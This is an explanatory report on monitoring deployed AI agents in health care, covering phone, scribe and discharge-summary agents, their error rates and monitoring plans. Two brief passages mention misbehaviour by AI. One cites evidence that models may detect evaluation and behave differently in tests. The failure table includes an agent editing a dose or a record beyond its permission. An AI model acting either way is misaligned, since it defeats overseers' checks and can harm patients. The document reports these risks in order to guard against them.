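# Safety monitoring of deployed AI agents in health care and other regulated sectors

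## What do AI agents do in health care, and what does monitoring them mean?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that carries out a task over several steps using tools such as a phone line, an appointment calendar or a patient records system. Hospitals, clinics and insurers now buy agents from specialist companies. By the end of 2026, agents were answering patients' calls, booking appointments and checking paperwork for insurance claims. In fewer places, they were phoning people at home after a hospital stay to ask about symptoms and medicines. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring and checking an agent while it is in real use. Health care needs this monitoring because a mistake can delay treatment or put a wrong dose into a record, and no member of staff is listening to most calls.

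### How an agent differs from a score or a draft

A language model is a program that continues text, and by itself it can only write. Software turns the model into an agent by running a loop. It sends the model instructions and the conversation so far, and the model returns either words for the patient or a tool call, which is a structured request such as a search for a free appointment on Thursday. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, repeating these steps until the task is finished. On the phone, speech recognition turns the patient's voice into text, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply. Most monitoring starts from the trace, which is the time-ordered record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results.

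Commercial products tend to be more complex. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, by Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), describes Polaris, the system behind the phone agents of their employer, the US company Hippocratic AI. One core model holds the conversation, more than thirty others check for specific issues, such as an overdose or a patient who needs human help, and a separate layer tests conditions before and after each tool call.

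Hospitals used predictive software long before AI agents. Readmission software calculates a risk score from fixed data about a patient, and a clinician decides how to use it. A drafting tool writes a visit note or a reply to a patient's message, and a clinician reads, corrects and signs it. In both cases, a clinician reviews the output before it affects the patient. An AI agent, however, may move an appointment or tell a patient to keep taking a tablet before anyone checks.

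The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper in August 2026 that grades software in roughly this way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two axes. The first runs from plain information, to information that directs an action, to supervised action, to fully autonomous action. The second measures how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives a health risk score as an example from the low end of the first axis, and prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders as examples from the high end. The FDA is only requesting comments, and the paper changes no rules. The scale is still useful, but a phone agent is hard to place on it. Most of what the agent tells a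 patient is information, but ending a call without involving a nurse is an action that nobody supervises at the time.

### Which agents are in use

Most of the agents that health systems run at scale do administrative work, according to executives interviewed by Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, one agent sorted more than 150,000 IT incident tickets in five months, and AI agents in the call centre confirm, move and cancel appointments. Intermountain also uses agents to compare clinical documentation with each insurer's requirements, and says they have improved the outcome of refused claims by 50%. An executive at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago said of high-stakes clinical work that "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts has not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

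Patients mostly encounter these systems by phone. *Tampa General's Arnold Says Voice Agent Hitting Right Notes* (2026) reports that Tampa General, a seven-hospital system in Florida, was losing about 40,000 calls a month because callers never got through. A voice agent now answers every incoming call. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) describes agents that can handle an entire inbound call to book a visit, request a refill or ask where to park. Amazon says that the agents give no clinical advice and that they transfer callers who have an urgent concern, are frustrated or ask for a person. A transfer from an agent to a person is called a handover.

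Some agents are closer to patient care. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the institute is putting a voice agent on that line at all eight of its North Carolina sites. In the pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the diverted callers had to say, which the percentage doesn't show. Luma Health sells agents that call or text patients before a colonoscopy and pass any clinical question to staff, along with the conversation so far (Luma Health, 2026).

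Calling patients after discharge is the clearest clinical example. Universal Health Services (UHS), a US hospital chain, began using an agent from Hippocratic AI at two subsidiaries, Healthcare Dive reported. The agent goes over medicines and discharge instructions, asks about new or worsening conditions and can connect the patient to a live nurse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *UHS launches AI agent to call patients after discharge*. About 40% of patients answer and 30% complete the call. UHS told Becker's Hospital Review that patients who complete it have about a 5% lower readmission rate than those who do not. Patients well enough to complete a call are probably healthier to begin with, so the difference is weak evidence that the call itself reduces readmissions.

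Total volumes are hard to determine. Hippocratic AI (2026) claimed more than 250 million patient interactions by August 2026, up from 115 million in the April paper by Mukherjee and colleagues. Both figures are the company's own counts. An "interaction" is probably smaller than a call, since Mukherjee and colleagues also report more than 10 million real patient calls. One customer, WellSpan Health in Pennsylvania and Maryland, accounts for nearly 2 million conversations in 13 months.

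Administrative tasks can also pose safety risks. A caller who wants to move an appointment, for example, may mention chest pain. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of patient-facing tasks, compared 12 health agents, and most scored lowest on profile management, its only purely administrative category. Agents built on the most advanced models scored 0.25 to 0.33 points lower in that category than on health concerns.

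### Who can see what

An invented running example helps show how knowledge is divided. A company sells hospitals a phone agent that calls patients after discharge, and patients answer 10,000 of its calls a day. The agent asks about symptoms and medicines and hands the call to a nurse when needed.

Mukherjee and colleagues report that 0.77% of Hippocratic AI's connected calls in August 2025 needed either an immediate transfer or a review by a person within 24 hours, and that 0.26% needed the immediate transfer. At those rates, 77 of the invented agent's 10,000 daily calls would need one or the other, including 26 that needed an immediate transfer, and no nurse would hear the other 9,923. The rates for post-discharge calls are presumably higher, because Hippocratic AI's total includes routine outreach to people who have not just left hospital.

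The vendor, the company that builds and sells the agent, holds the trace of every call. But it does not learn that a patient later returned through the emergency department unless the hospital reports it.

The hospital is the customer, and it sees roughly the reverse of what the vendor sees. It has the admissions records, laboratory results and complaints, but it knows the agent's instructions and model version only as far as the vendor discloses them. Many vendors build on a general-purpose language model from another company, the model supplier. The supplier knows when it changes the model but has little idea how the change affects a particular conversation, such as one about blood thinners.

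The clinician, here the nurse who takes the handovers, doesn't see the cases that the agent failed to pass on. The patient hears only one call and knows things about their body that no record contains, but may be unable to tell when advice is wrong. The FDA's discussion paper treats that difficulty as a possible reason for tighter controls on patient-facing software, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

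*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes obstacles to pooling this knowledge. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a supplier's privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. A missed symptom can therefore go unnoticed unless someone combines the vendor's trace, where the call looks smooth and friendly, with the hospital's records, where the result looks like an ordinary readmission.

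### Why testing before release is not enough

Vendors do test their agents, some on a large scale. Before release, Hippocratic AI had 6,527 licensed US clinicians assess 306,965 test interactions. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from this that thorough validation before deployment "can ensure AI safety in healthcare settings", but their paper also contains good reasons to doubt that conclusion.

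Testing is difficult partly because a language model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. Passing a test therefore shows that the agent can handle a situation, but not how often it will. If the invented agent mishandles one call in 5,000, a test of 1,000 calls would miss the fault about 82% of the time, yet the fault would occur twice a day on average in service. A test on Hippocratic AI's scale would catch a fault like that, but even a test that large would miss faults that its conditions never provoke.

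A nurse who plays a patient in a test knows which symptoms matter and tends to name them, while real patients answer indirectly, talk over a television and change language mid-call. Mukherjee and colleagues mention a heatwave safety call that opened in English and reached someone who spoke only Spanish, and speech recognition that turns the Spanish "sí" into the letter C. When the company's reviewers audited live calls, they traced 60% of the calls with form-filling errors to speech recognition or the application's setup, problems that testing the language model on clean text would not have found.

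Inputs also change after release. Hospitals rewrite discharge instructions, and new medicines arrive. The callers may change too. Bruce (2026) reports in *Patients' AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* that Nabile Safdar, chief AI officer at Emory Healthcare, expects patients to send their own AI agents, which health systems will have to block or accommodate. The product itself changes whenever the vendor edits its instructions or the supplier updates the underlying model.

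Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some language models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use. It's unclear how much this matters for a phone agent with a narrow script, but it's another reason to measure how agents behave in use. Crowell & Moring note that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which would make it more important that the monitoring works.

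### NIST's definition and its six categories

In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, published the most systematic attempt so far to define such monitoring. Rao and colleagues wrote the report, NIST AI 800-4, for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the report, "post-deployment" means the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, so a pilot in two hospitals counts. "Monitoring" means any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. It covers the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not broader questions such as how fast hospitals adopt AI.

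The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and the largest had 157 attendees. Staff also reviewed 87 papers. For an early draft, they also asked three language models to propose a scheme for categorizing the material. Two reviewers later sorted statements from the workshops and papers into categories. The result is a careful record of practitioners' concerns and researchers' published work. It does not test whether any form of monitoring prevents harm, and it does not focus on hospitals.

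The examples in the right-hand column apply the six categories to the invented phone agent.

| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Nurses listen to a sample of calls and count symptoms that the agent should have handed over |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | The vendor tracks dropped calls, slow replies and lost connections to the records system |
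| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | The hospital asks patients whether they knew they were talking to software and understood the advice |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | The vendor looks for callers who pose as a patient to obtain a medicines list |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | An auditor checks that the agent confirmed identity before discussing health information |
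| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | The hospital compares missed handovers and readmissions across age and language groups |

The example given for the last category is a real concern for an agent that phones patients. In *PatientAgentBench*, most of the 12 agents scored lowest on safety with senior or middle-aged patients, the groups that a post-discharge agent mostly calls.

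Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, and in practice the overlap is large. If the invented agent mishears the name of a blood thinner and records the wrong drug, that is a functionality failure. It is also a human factors failure if the patient noticed the error but let it pass because the voice sounded confident, and it belongs under large-scale impacts if it happens mainly to Spanish speakers. One workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and the six headings only partly solve this problem. None of them is patient safety, so a hospital that adopts the scheme as a checklist still has to decide which heading covers a patient who was harmed.

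## What goes wrong after an agent is put into service?

The main reason to monitor an AI agent is to find mistakes that leave a normal-looking record, since staff and patients will complain anyway about those that are obvious within seconds. The table lists the failures that monitoring has to catch, with examples from the invented agent that phones patients after discharge. The last column is an inference from who holds which records, not a research finding.

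| Failure | Example | Who would notice without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The agent's note leaves out the dizziness that the patient mentioned | Probably nobody, unless a clinician hears about the dizziness some other way |
| Invented content | The note contains a blood pressure reading that the patient never gave | The patient, if they read the note |
| Unsafe advice | The agent tells a patient with a newly swollen leg to rest it | A clinician would, but none is on the call |
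| Missed handover | The patient mentions chest pain and the agent moves to its next question | The patient, perhaps, once the pain gets worse |
| Needless handover | The agent transfers a question about parking to a nurse | The nurse, at once |
| Wrong tool action | The agent books the follow-up visit for someone with the same surname | Either patient or the clinic, often on the day of the visit |
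| Action outside permission | The agent changes a dose in a medicines list that it should only read | A pharmacist, if the new dose looks odd |
| Silent technical failure | Symptom reports stop reaching the patient's record after a software update | A clinician who goes looking for a report |
| Worse service for some groups | The agent mishears Spanish speakers more often than English speakers | Nobody, because each patient hears only their own call |

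Research on these failures mostly counts errors or asks clinicians how much harm an error could do. All the error rates in this section come from one of these two methods, so they do not show how often errors actually harmed patients, for example by causing them to take a wrong dose or return to hospital.

### Omissions and invented content in hospital documents

Stanford Health Care piloted MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts the part of a discharge summary that tells a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a 10-week trial from August 2025 on a 24-bed unit with 11 physicians. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that each night the agent wrote a draft from the admission notes and the latest progress note, revised it against the other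 notes in date order, and added citations to limit invented content. Physicians received the drafts by email every morning and could ignore them.

The agent wrote 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the final documents. They also rated 100 of the unedited summaries and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations (content that the model made up) in 2%. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm. These results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the pilot, reports that nine of the other 12 summaries were unlikely to cause even mild harm, one was likely and one extremely likely to cause mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm.

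In the moderate case, the worst rating in the study, the summary correctly stated that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later concluded that the summary posed no risk, so the rating was open to dispute.

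The study found that physicians could identify the omissions during review, TechTarget reports. That is reassuring for a discharge summary, whose reader has just treated the patient, but much less so for the phone agent's note, because nobody who reads it was on the call.

A sample of 100 can't rule out rare, serious errors. None of the rated summaries seemed likely to cause severe harm, but a fault that occurs in 3% of summaries would be absent from a sample of 100 about one time in twenty. Across the pilot's 384 discharges, that rate would affect 11 or 12 patients. Physicians also rated 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, so if they discarded bad summaries without rating them, the reported error rates are too low. According to the abstract, the pilot took place at a single site with patients who were less severely ill than usual.

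The raters were also the agent's users. They believed that it saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but the records system's time logs showed a saving of at most three minutes. Their harm ratings may still be accurate, but basing a monitoring programme on users' impressions alone would be unwise.

Doctors' summaries also contain mistakes. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* describes a comparison at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 22 physicians reviewed both kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays without knowing which was which. The model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors and the doctors' 1.8, according to Practical Reviews. Yet the reviewers had no overall preference, and the researchers rated the model's potential for harm as low, Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports. A hospital that counted only errors would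 rank the model well behind its doctors, but it might see little difference if it weighted errors by severity.

Omissions also outnumbered hallucinations in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of patient chart summaries generated by a hospital records system. Ten physicians commented on 147 summaries, reporting omissions in 46 and hallucinations in 5. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the chart had "moderate". A reader who doubts a word like that can quickly check it against the chart, but finding an omission requires reading the whole chart, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

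### Error rates for AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which a clinician signs. It is simpler than the phone agent, but it also has to turn speech into a medical record, and researchers have studied it on a larger scale.

Taylor and colleagues (2026) report on 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 notes and found no significant errors in 337 of them (94.7%). An earlier version of the paper reported accidental omissions in 18% of notes, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. In a set of 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited. Some physicians changed fewer than 2% of the scribe's words on average, and one changed 69%.

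By a rough estimate from these figures, about 400 of the 7,545 notes contained a significant error, and physicians signed about 60 of those without changing a word. This assumes that the rated notes were typical and that physicians skipped editing at random. The second assumption probably makes 60 too high, because physicians are more likely to edit a note when they see an error. However, the 60 also leaves out any errors that physicians missed in notes they did edit. The estimate covers errors in the record and does not measure how many patients were injured.

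British family doctors, answering from memory, report similar problems. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey with 141 current users of such tools, 44% said they find errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor.

People are much more likely to catch an error that looks strange. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that an AI scribe used by Dutch-speaking cardiologists turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A doctor would notice these errors before signing the note. The same scribe once wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a cardiology note after a patient had talked about their cancer history. This error is more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary instruction.

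Low error rates can also hide an important mistake. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as audio on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, or 2%. Nine of the 46 errors were wrong dates of birth. In another, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergy.

### Unsafe advice

The most detailed numbers on unsafe advice concern general-purpose chatbots, which have no access to the patient's record. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 questions to four of them: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3. They typed each question into the chatbots' public websites as a patient might, for example "How do I know if it's heartburn?" Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers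 without knowing which chatbot had written them. An acceptable answer had to match what a board-certified physician would write.

| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 27.5% | between Claude's rate and Llama's |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama | 43.2% | 13.1% |

An answer counted as "unsafe" if acting on any part of it could harm the patient. Several answers recommended giving babies water, for example to treat constipation, even though this can kill a young infant. The most common fault was failing to ask a question that the answer depended on. For example, when asked about sciatica in pregnancy, GPT-4o accepted the patient's diagnosis and never raised the possibility of early labour.

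The study has limits as evidence about agents. Only one physician judged each question, so there is no measure of how often physicians would disagree. The answers date from late 2024, and newer models have replaced all four. The researchers also lacked a comparable error rate for human doctors. They estimate that chatbots could give more than two million unsafe answers a month, but they took the rate from questions chosen for their high potential for harm and applied it to every medical question people ask. A phone agent with the patient's discharge notes and a list of questions to ask should do better, but it can still fail in the same way if it accepts the patient's explanation of a symptom without questioning it.

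The four chatbots mostly failed on different questions. There were only nine questions that all four failed, and the correlations between their results were weak to moderate (0.26 to 0.38). A vendor that builds its checks around one model's known mistakes therefore can't assume those checks will work for the next model.

In February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, nutrition and other topics for a *BMJ Open* study. About half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The researchers classed 19.6% as highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026). Duke University's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* (2026) describes an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations, where a recurring problem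 was technically correct advice that was unsafe because it missed the patient's medical context. A check that only compares an agent's statements with a medical reference would pass such advice.

ECRI, an independent US patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first in its list of health technology hazards for 2026. The list draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and ECRI's own device testing, according to its *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026*. Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* reports that one chatbot approved an electrode placement that would have put the patient at risk of burns. The ranking is an expert judgement about priorities and gives no injury rate. It also has limited relevance to agents, because ECRI deliberately tested only general chatbots and left out products designed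 for health care, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*.

### How an agent misses a handover

A missed handover can follow from a series of steps that each look acceptable. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Beyond Component Testing* with a constructed example of an agent that supports patients after surgery. They took some of the mechanisms from published research but invented the defects and thresholds, so the example shows how such a failure could happen, not how often it does.

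1. A patient sends a message about a new symptom.
2. The agent retrieves the chart and finds kidney test results that are 105 minutes old. The hospital's policy for decisions about medicines sets a limit of 60 minutes.
3. The agent classifies the symptom as routine discomfort. When the researchers' imagined monitor replays the message in different words with the same meaning, the classification changes.
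4. The agent drafts advice on adjusting the patient's medicines and doesn't alert clinical staff.
5. It logs the episode as resolved, without a link to the chart data it used.
6. A follow-up task enters the nurses' queue at low priority and misses their change of shift.

Every component in this example could pass its own tests. The records tool returned well-formed data, the classifier met its accuracy target on test cases, and the message to the patient was fluent. A nurse who opened the log would see a resolved case.

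Mirto and colleagues point out that the agent would have failed to alert staff even with fresh test results, so the old results were not the cause, though they look like it. A check on the age of the data would have stopped this episode at the second step, before the dangerous one, but the same agent would make the same mistake with a patient whose tests were recent. To find the fault, someone has to compare the patient's message with the agent's decision not to call a nurse.

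Some systems have no automatic handover to a person. *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* is the protocol for a study of patients who have had a blocked heart artery opened. The study's question-answering system can't send real-time alerts or escalate a case to the clinical team. The protocol acknowledges this limit and describes the product as an educational tool. Staff review the logs daily and tell patients to call a doctor or an emergency line about chest pain. But a frightened patient may still report chest pain to the system, and hours could pass before a person reads the message.

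Needless handovers are easier to see than missed ones, and trying to reduce them can cause more to be missed. In the running example, 26 of 10,000 daily calls need an immediate handover. If the agent also hands over 1% of the remaining calls by mistake, nurses receive about 100 needless handovers a day, and roughly four out of five handovers are false alarms. Nurses will have good reason to complain, and the vendor will be tempted to make the agent hand over fewer calls. That will probably increase the number of missed handovers. Nurses never see those calls and so can't complain about them, and a hospital that tracks only the handovers it receives would record the change as an improvement.

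### Wrong actions and silent faults

An agent can handle a conversation correctly and still take the wrong action. Suppose the phone agent tells a patient "Thursday at ten" and then sends the booking system a request for Friday. A reviewer who only listened to the recording would miss the error. To catch it, someone has to compare what the agent said with the tool call in the trace.

Actions outside the agent's permission are even harder to spot, because they may be exactly what the caller wanted. A hospital might intend the agent only to move appointments but give it the same account rights as a human scheduler, including the right to edit contact details. When a caller asks it to change the phone number on a relative's record, the agent does so, and the caller hangs up satisfied. The change might be harmless, or it might send the relative's next test result to the wrong person.

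Mirto and colleagues propose measuring problems like these with an unsafe-action rate, the share of an agent's actions that break a safety limit or an authorization rule. They warn that someone must first define and label what counts as unsafe, and that the rate can hide a rare but severe event. For the phone agent, one altered dose among thousands of correct bookings would barely change the rate.

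Silent technical failures can even be part of the design. *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)*, the design of an Australian trial for people with an irregular heart rhythm, describes automated phone calls that ask a patient to repeat an answer the software hasn't understood. After two attempts, the call moves on. This sensibly keeps patients from getting stuck in a loop, but it also means a call can finish without getting the answer that mattered. If the vendor's main statistic is completed calls, that call counts as a success. A full outage is much easier to detect, because everyone notices when the phones stop working.

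### When some patients get worse service

Unequal service shows up only when someone compares groups, and the evidence so far is patchy. RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes* reports that the US Veterans Health Administration tested 11 AI scribes against 18 clinicians, all working from recordings of standardized visits, and found the scribes' notes consistently worse. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted press coverage of the test, gives scores for individual cases. When the patient and clinician both wore masks, the clinicians' notes scored 42.2 and the scribes' 34.8. In two cases with accented speakers, the gaps were about three points and not statistically significant, but two cases are too few to show that accents make no difference.

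Of the British family doctors, 38% reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35% when the patient had a complex medical history. Both situations are common among older patients, who are also the most likely to get a call after a hospital stay.

An agent can get a better response from the group expected to respond less. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* cites a multilingual phone agent that offered patients a home test for bowel cancer. Spanish speakers opted in at a rate of 18.2%, compared with 7.1% for English speakers. The article presents this as a sign that voice agents can reduce inequality. That may be right, but the two groups could also have differed in how many people had already had the test.

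Reviewers who read one note at a time can't detect this kind of problem. In the earlier version of Taylor and colleagues' paper, physicians found bias in only 1% of notes, but they were looking for biased content in each note. A scribe could write neutral notes and still leave out twice as many symptoms for patients who speak through an interpreter.

### Why harm to patients is rarely counted

Researchers have written much more about possible harm than about harm that occurred. *The Risks to Patients Associated with Using Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of AI in pharmacy, found 196 studies that discussed harm from inaccurate output. Most of the studies that discussed hallucination mentioned the risk only in passing. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* describes a literature search up to August 2026, in which systematic reviews consistently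 identified the lack of assessment after deployment as a critical gap.

Some of the evidence is anecdotal. Draelos and colleagues mention press and social media accounts of an elderly man who was falsely reassured by ChatGPT during a brief interruption of blood flow to his brain, and of another man who went to hospital on its advice in time to save his life. Nobody knows how many similar conversations ended uneventfully, so these stories can't establish how often ChatGPT harms or helps people.

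The researchers also suspect that serious cases go unreported, because few people would think to search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. A hospital that uses a phone agent could miss cases for the same reason. Its count of patients harmed by the agent will stay at zero unless someone checks whether each readmitted patient spoke to the agent in the preceding days.

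## Who does the monitoring, and by what plan?

Anyone who holds both the call records and the admission records can check whether a readmitted patient spoke to the agent, but someone has to be responsible for doing so. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions and research groups monitored their AI models by ad hoc methods. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical centre recalled that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". The centre then settled on one check a year, which the officer now considers too crude. On that schedule, a fault that appeared the day after a check could affect about 3.6 million of the invented phone agent's calls before the next one.

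### The jobs on each side

The vendor and the hospital each have only part of the evidence, so both need monitoring staff. The table shows one way to divide the work for the phone agent.

| Role | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical safety lead | Vendor | Decides which errors are dangerous and can stop a type of call |
| Engineer on call | Vendor | Responds at any hour when calls fail or reports stop reaching the hospital |
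| Nurse or physician reviewer | Vendor, sometimes the hospital too | Listens to a sample of calls and marks missed symptoms and bad advice |
| Clinical owner | Hospital | Answers for the agent's effect on patients and on the staff who work with it |
| Technical owner | Hospital | Follows the vendor's updates and the link to the records system |
| Central governance team | Hospital | Approves the monitoring plan and checks that the owners follow it |

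Titles for the people responsible vary a good deal. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, call the two owners within the hospital the business owner and the technology owner. They say a hospital needs its own technology owner even for a product it buys, and some hospitals give the job to someone in IT. IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. A playbook from DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, instead assigns a single named "model steward" who works with a safety and performance board.

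A single steward makes it obvious whom to call, but a group of three is more likely to include someone who understands the problem. For an agent that phones patients around the clock, this choice probably matters less than whether any one steward can stop the calls alone.

Few hospitals would want to make one executive responsible for all of this monitoring. Stanford has a chief data scientist but no chief AI officer, because "it's not one person's job to make AI work", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models*.

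Reviewers improve safety only if someone, such as an engineer, has time to act on what they find. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws lessons from 350,000 conversations that people had with an AI coach between therapy sessions. It advises clinicians to ask a vendor how often people review conversations, how the vendor selects them and what happens after a reviewer finds a problem. If the system works, the vendor should be able to point to changes that followed from reviews, such as a new threshold for raising an alert or a different way of responding to users.

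### Stanford's framework

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care now uses. It has three principles:

- System integrity means that the system runs. Staff track its uptime and errors, and watch for side effects when other hospital software changes.
- Performance means that the system's output stays accurate as medical practice changes, since new practices also change the data it receives.
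- Impact means that the system still benefits clinicians and patients.

For the phone agent, a symptom report that never reaches the record is a failure of system integrity, and a missed mention of chest pain is a failure of performance. An agent could also handle every call correctly without helping anyone, which would be a failure of impact. The three principles are easier to remember than NIST's six categories, but they don't list security and compliance separately.

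Each monitoring plan at Stanford specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person should do. A dashboard alone does not specify the last two, so missed handovers can increase for months if everyone who sees the chart assumes that someone else is dealing with the problem.

In a 2025 conference talk, Keyes, a data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gave the example of a language model that reads a patient's notes, recommends whether the patient should see a specialist, and cites its evidence from the chart. A clinician then agrees or disagrees, and the records system stores the decision. If clinicians start to disagree more often, the data science team looks for the cause, which might be a change in how doctors write their notes or a prompt that needs adjusting.

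The same talk describes the monitoring of ChatEHR, a tool that more than 4,000 Stanford clinicians were using to ask questions about patients' charts. A report for August 2025 estimated how often three of the models behind the ChatEHR tools made claims that the chart didn't support. GPT-4o mini, an older model, did so far more often than the other two, and the team recommended replacing it. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains that every request to a language model passes through one gateway that logs it, which is part of the reason Stanford can make such comparisons. A hospital that buys eight agents from eight vendors would need to build its own gateway or require access to the vendors' logs in its contracts.

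A bigger obstacle to copying Stanford's approach for a phone agent is that no clinician agrees or disagrees with the agent during most of its calls. Keyes said that Stanford always designs its deployments with a clinician in the loop, so the hospital collects expert judgements as a by-product of normal work. With a phone agent, the hospital or the vendor has to pay someone to make those judgements afterwards.

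It's also unclear how much safer the framework makes patients. Keyes and colleagues offer it as a template and starting point, based on the hospital's own deployments. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers have argued enough for monitoring and should now produce evidence on how to do it, including which metrics should trigger action.

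Choosing the metrics can go wrong too. At the University of California, San Francisco, panels rated possible measures, and a measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and at least 5 for feasibility, according to UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring*. The feasibility cutoff is a sensible way to avoid a plan nobody can carry out, but it could eliminate the measure that matters most for a phone agent, the number of missed handovers, because someone has to listen to calls to find them.

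### A plan for the phone agent

*Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a viewpoint article, recommends writing the monitoring plan before launch. Its plan would include several items beyond Stanford's four, including the system's baseline performance, the data feeds the plan depends on, alert thresholds and the conditions for withdrawing the system.

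The plan below uses Stanford's format and is for one hospital where patients answer 300 of the agent's calls a day. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real hospital would set its own after a pilot.

| Principle | Measure | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Symptom reports that fail to reach the patient's record | Automatic check every hour | Vendor's engineer on call | Resend each missing report. If more than five go missing in a day, pause new calls and tell the technical owner |
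| Performance | Missed handovers among 20 calls a day that nurses listen to | Daily for each case, weekly for the rate | Vendor's clinical safety lead | For a missed emergency symptom, tell the clinical owner at once so that a nurse can phone the patient. After a second miss of the same kind in a week, stop that type of call |
| Performance | Results on 100 test calls written by the hospital's nurses | Before every change to the model or its instructions | Hospital's technical owner | If the agent fails an emergency case that it used to pass, block the change |
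| Impact | Readmissions within seven days of a call | Weekly | Hospital's clinical owner | Read the trace of each call and report any missed warning sign to the vendor and the governance team |
| Impact | Share of handovers that the nurses considered needless | Monthly | Hospital's clinical owner | If it exceeds half, ask the vendor for a fix, and accept the fix only if missed handovers do not rise |

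The task in the readmission row is the only one that neither the company nor the hospital could carry out alone. It is also the most likely to lapse, because nothing stops working when a busy clinical owner skips it for a week.

The test calls protect the hospital against changes it didn't ask for. Keyes pointed out that outside companies update and retire the models hospitals rely on, and Stanford keeps its own test cases to compare a new model with the old one. The technical owner can block a change, but if the supplier is about to switch off the old model, refusing the new one will eventually leave the hospital without an agent. The hospital therefore needs a plan for making the agent's calls some other way.

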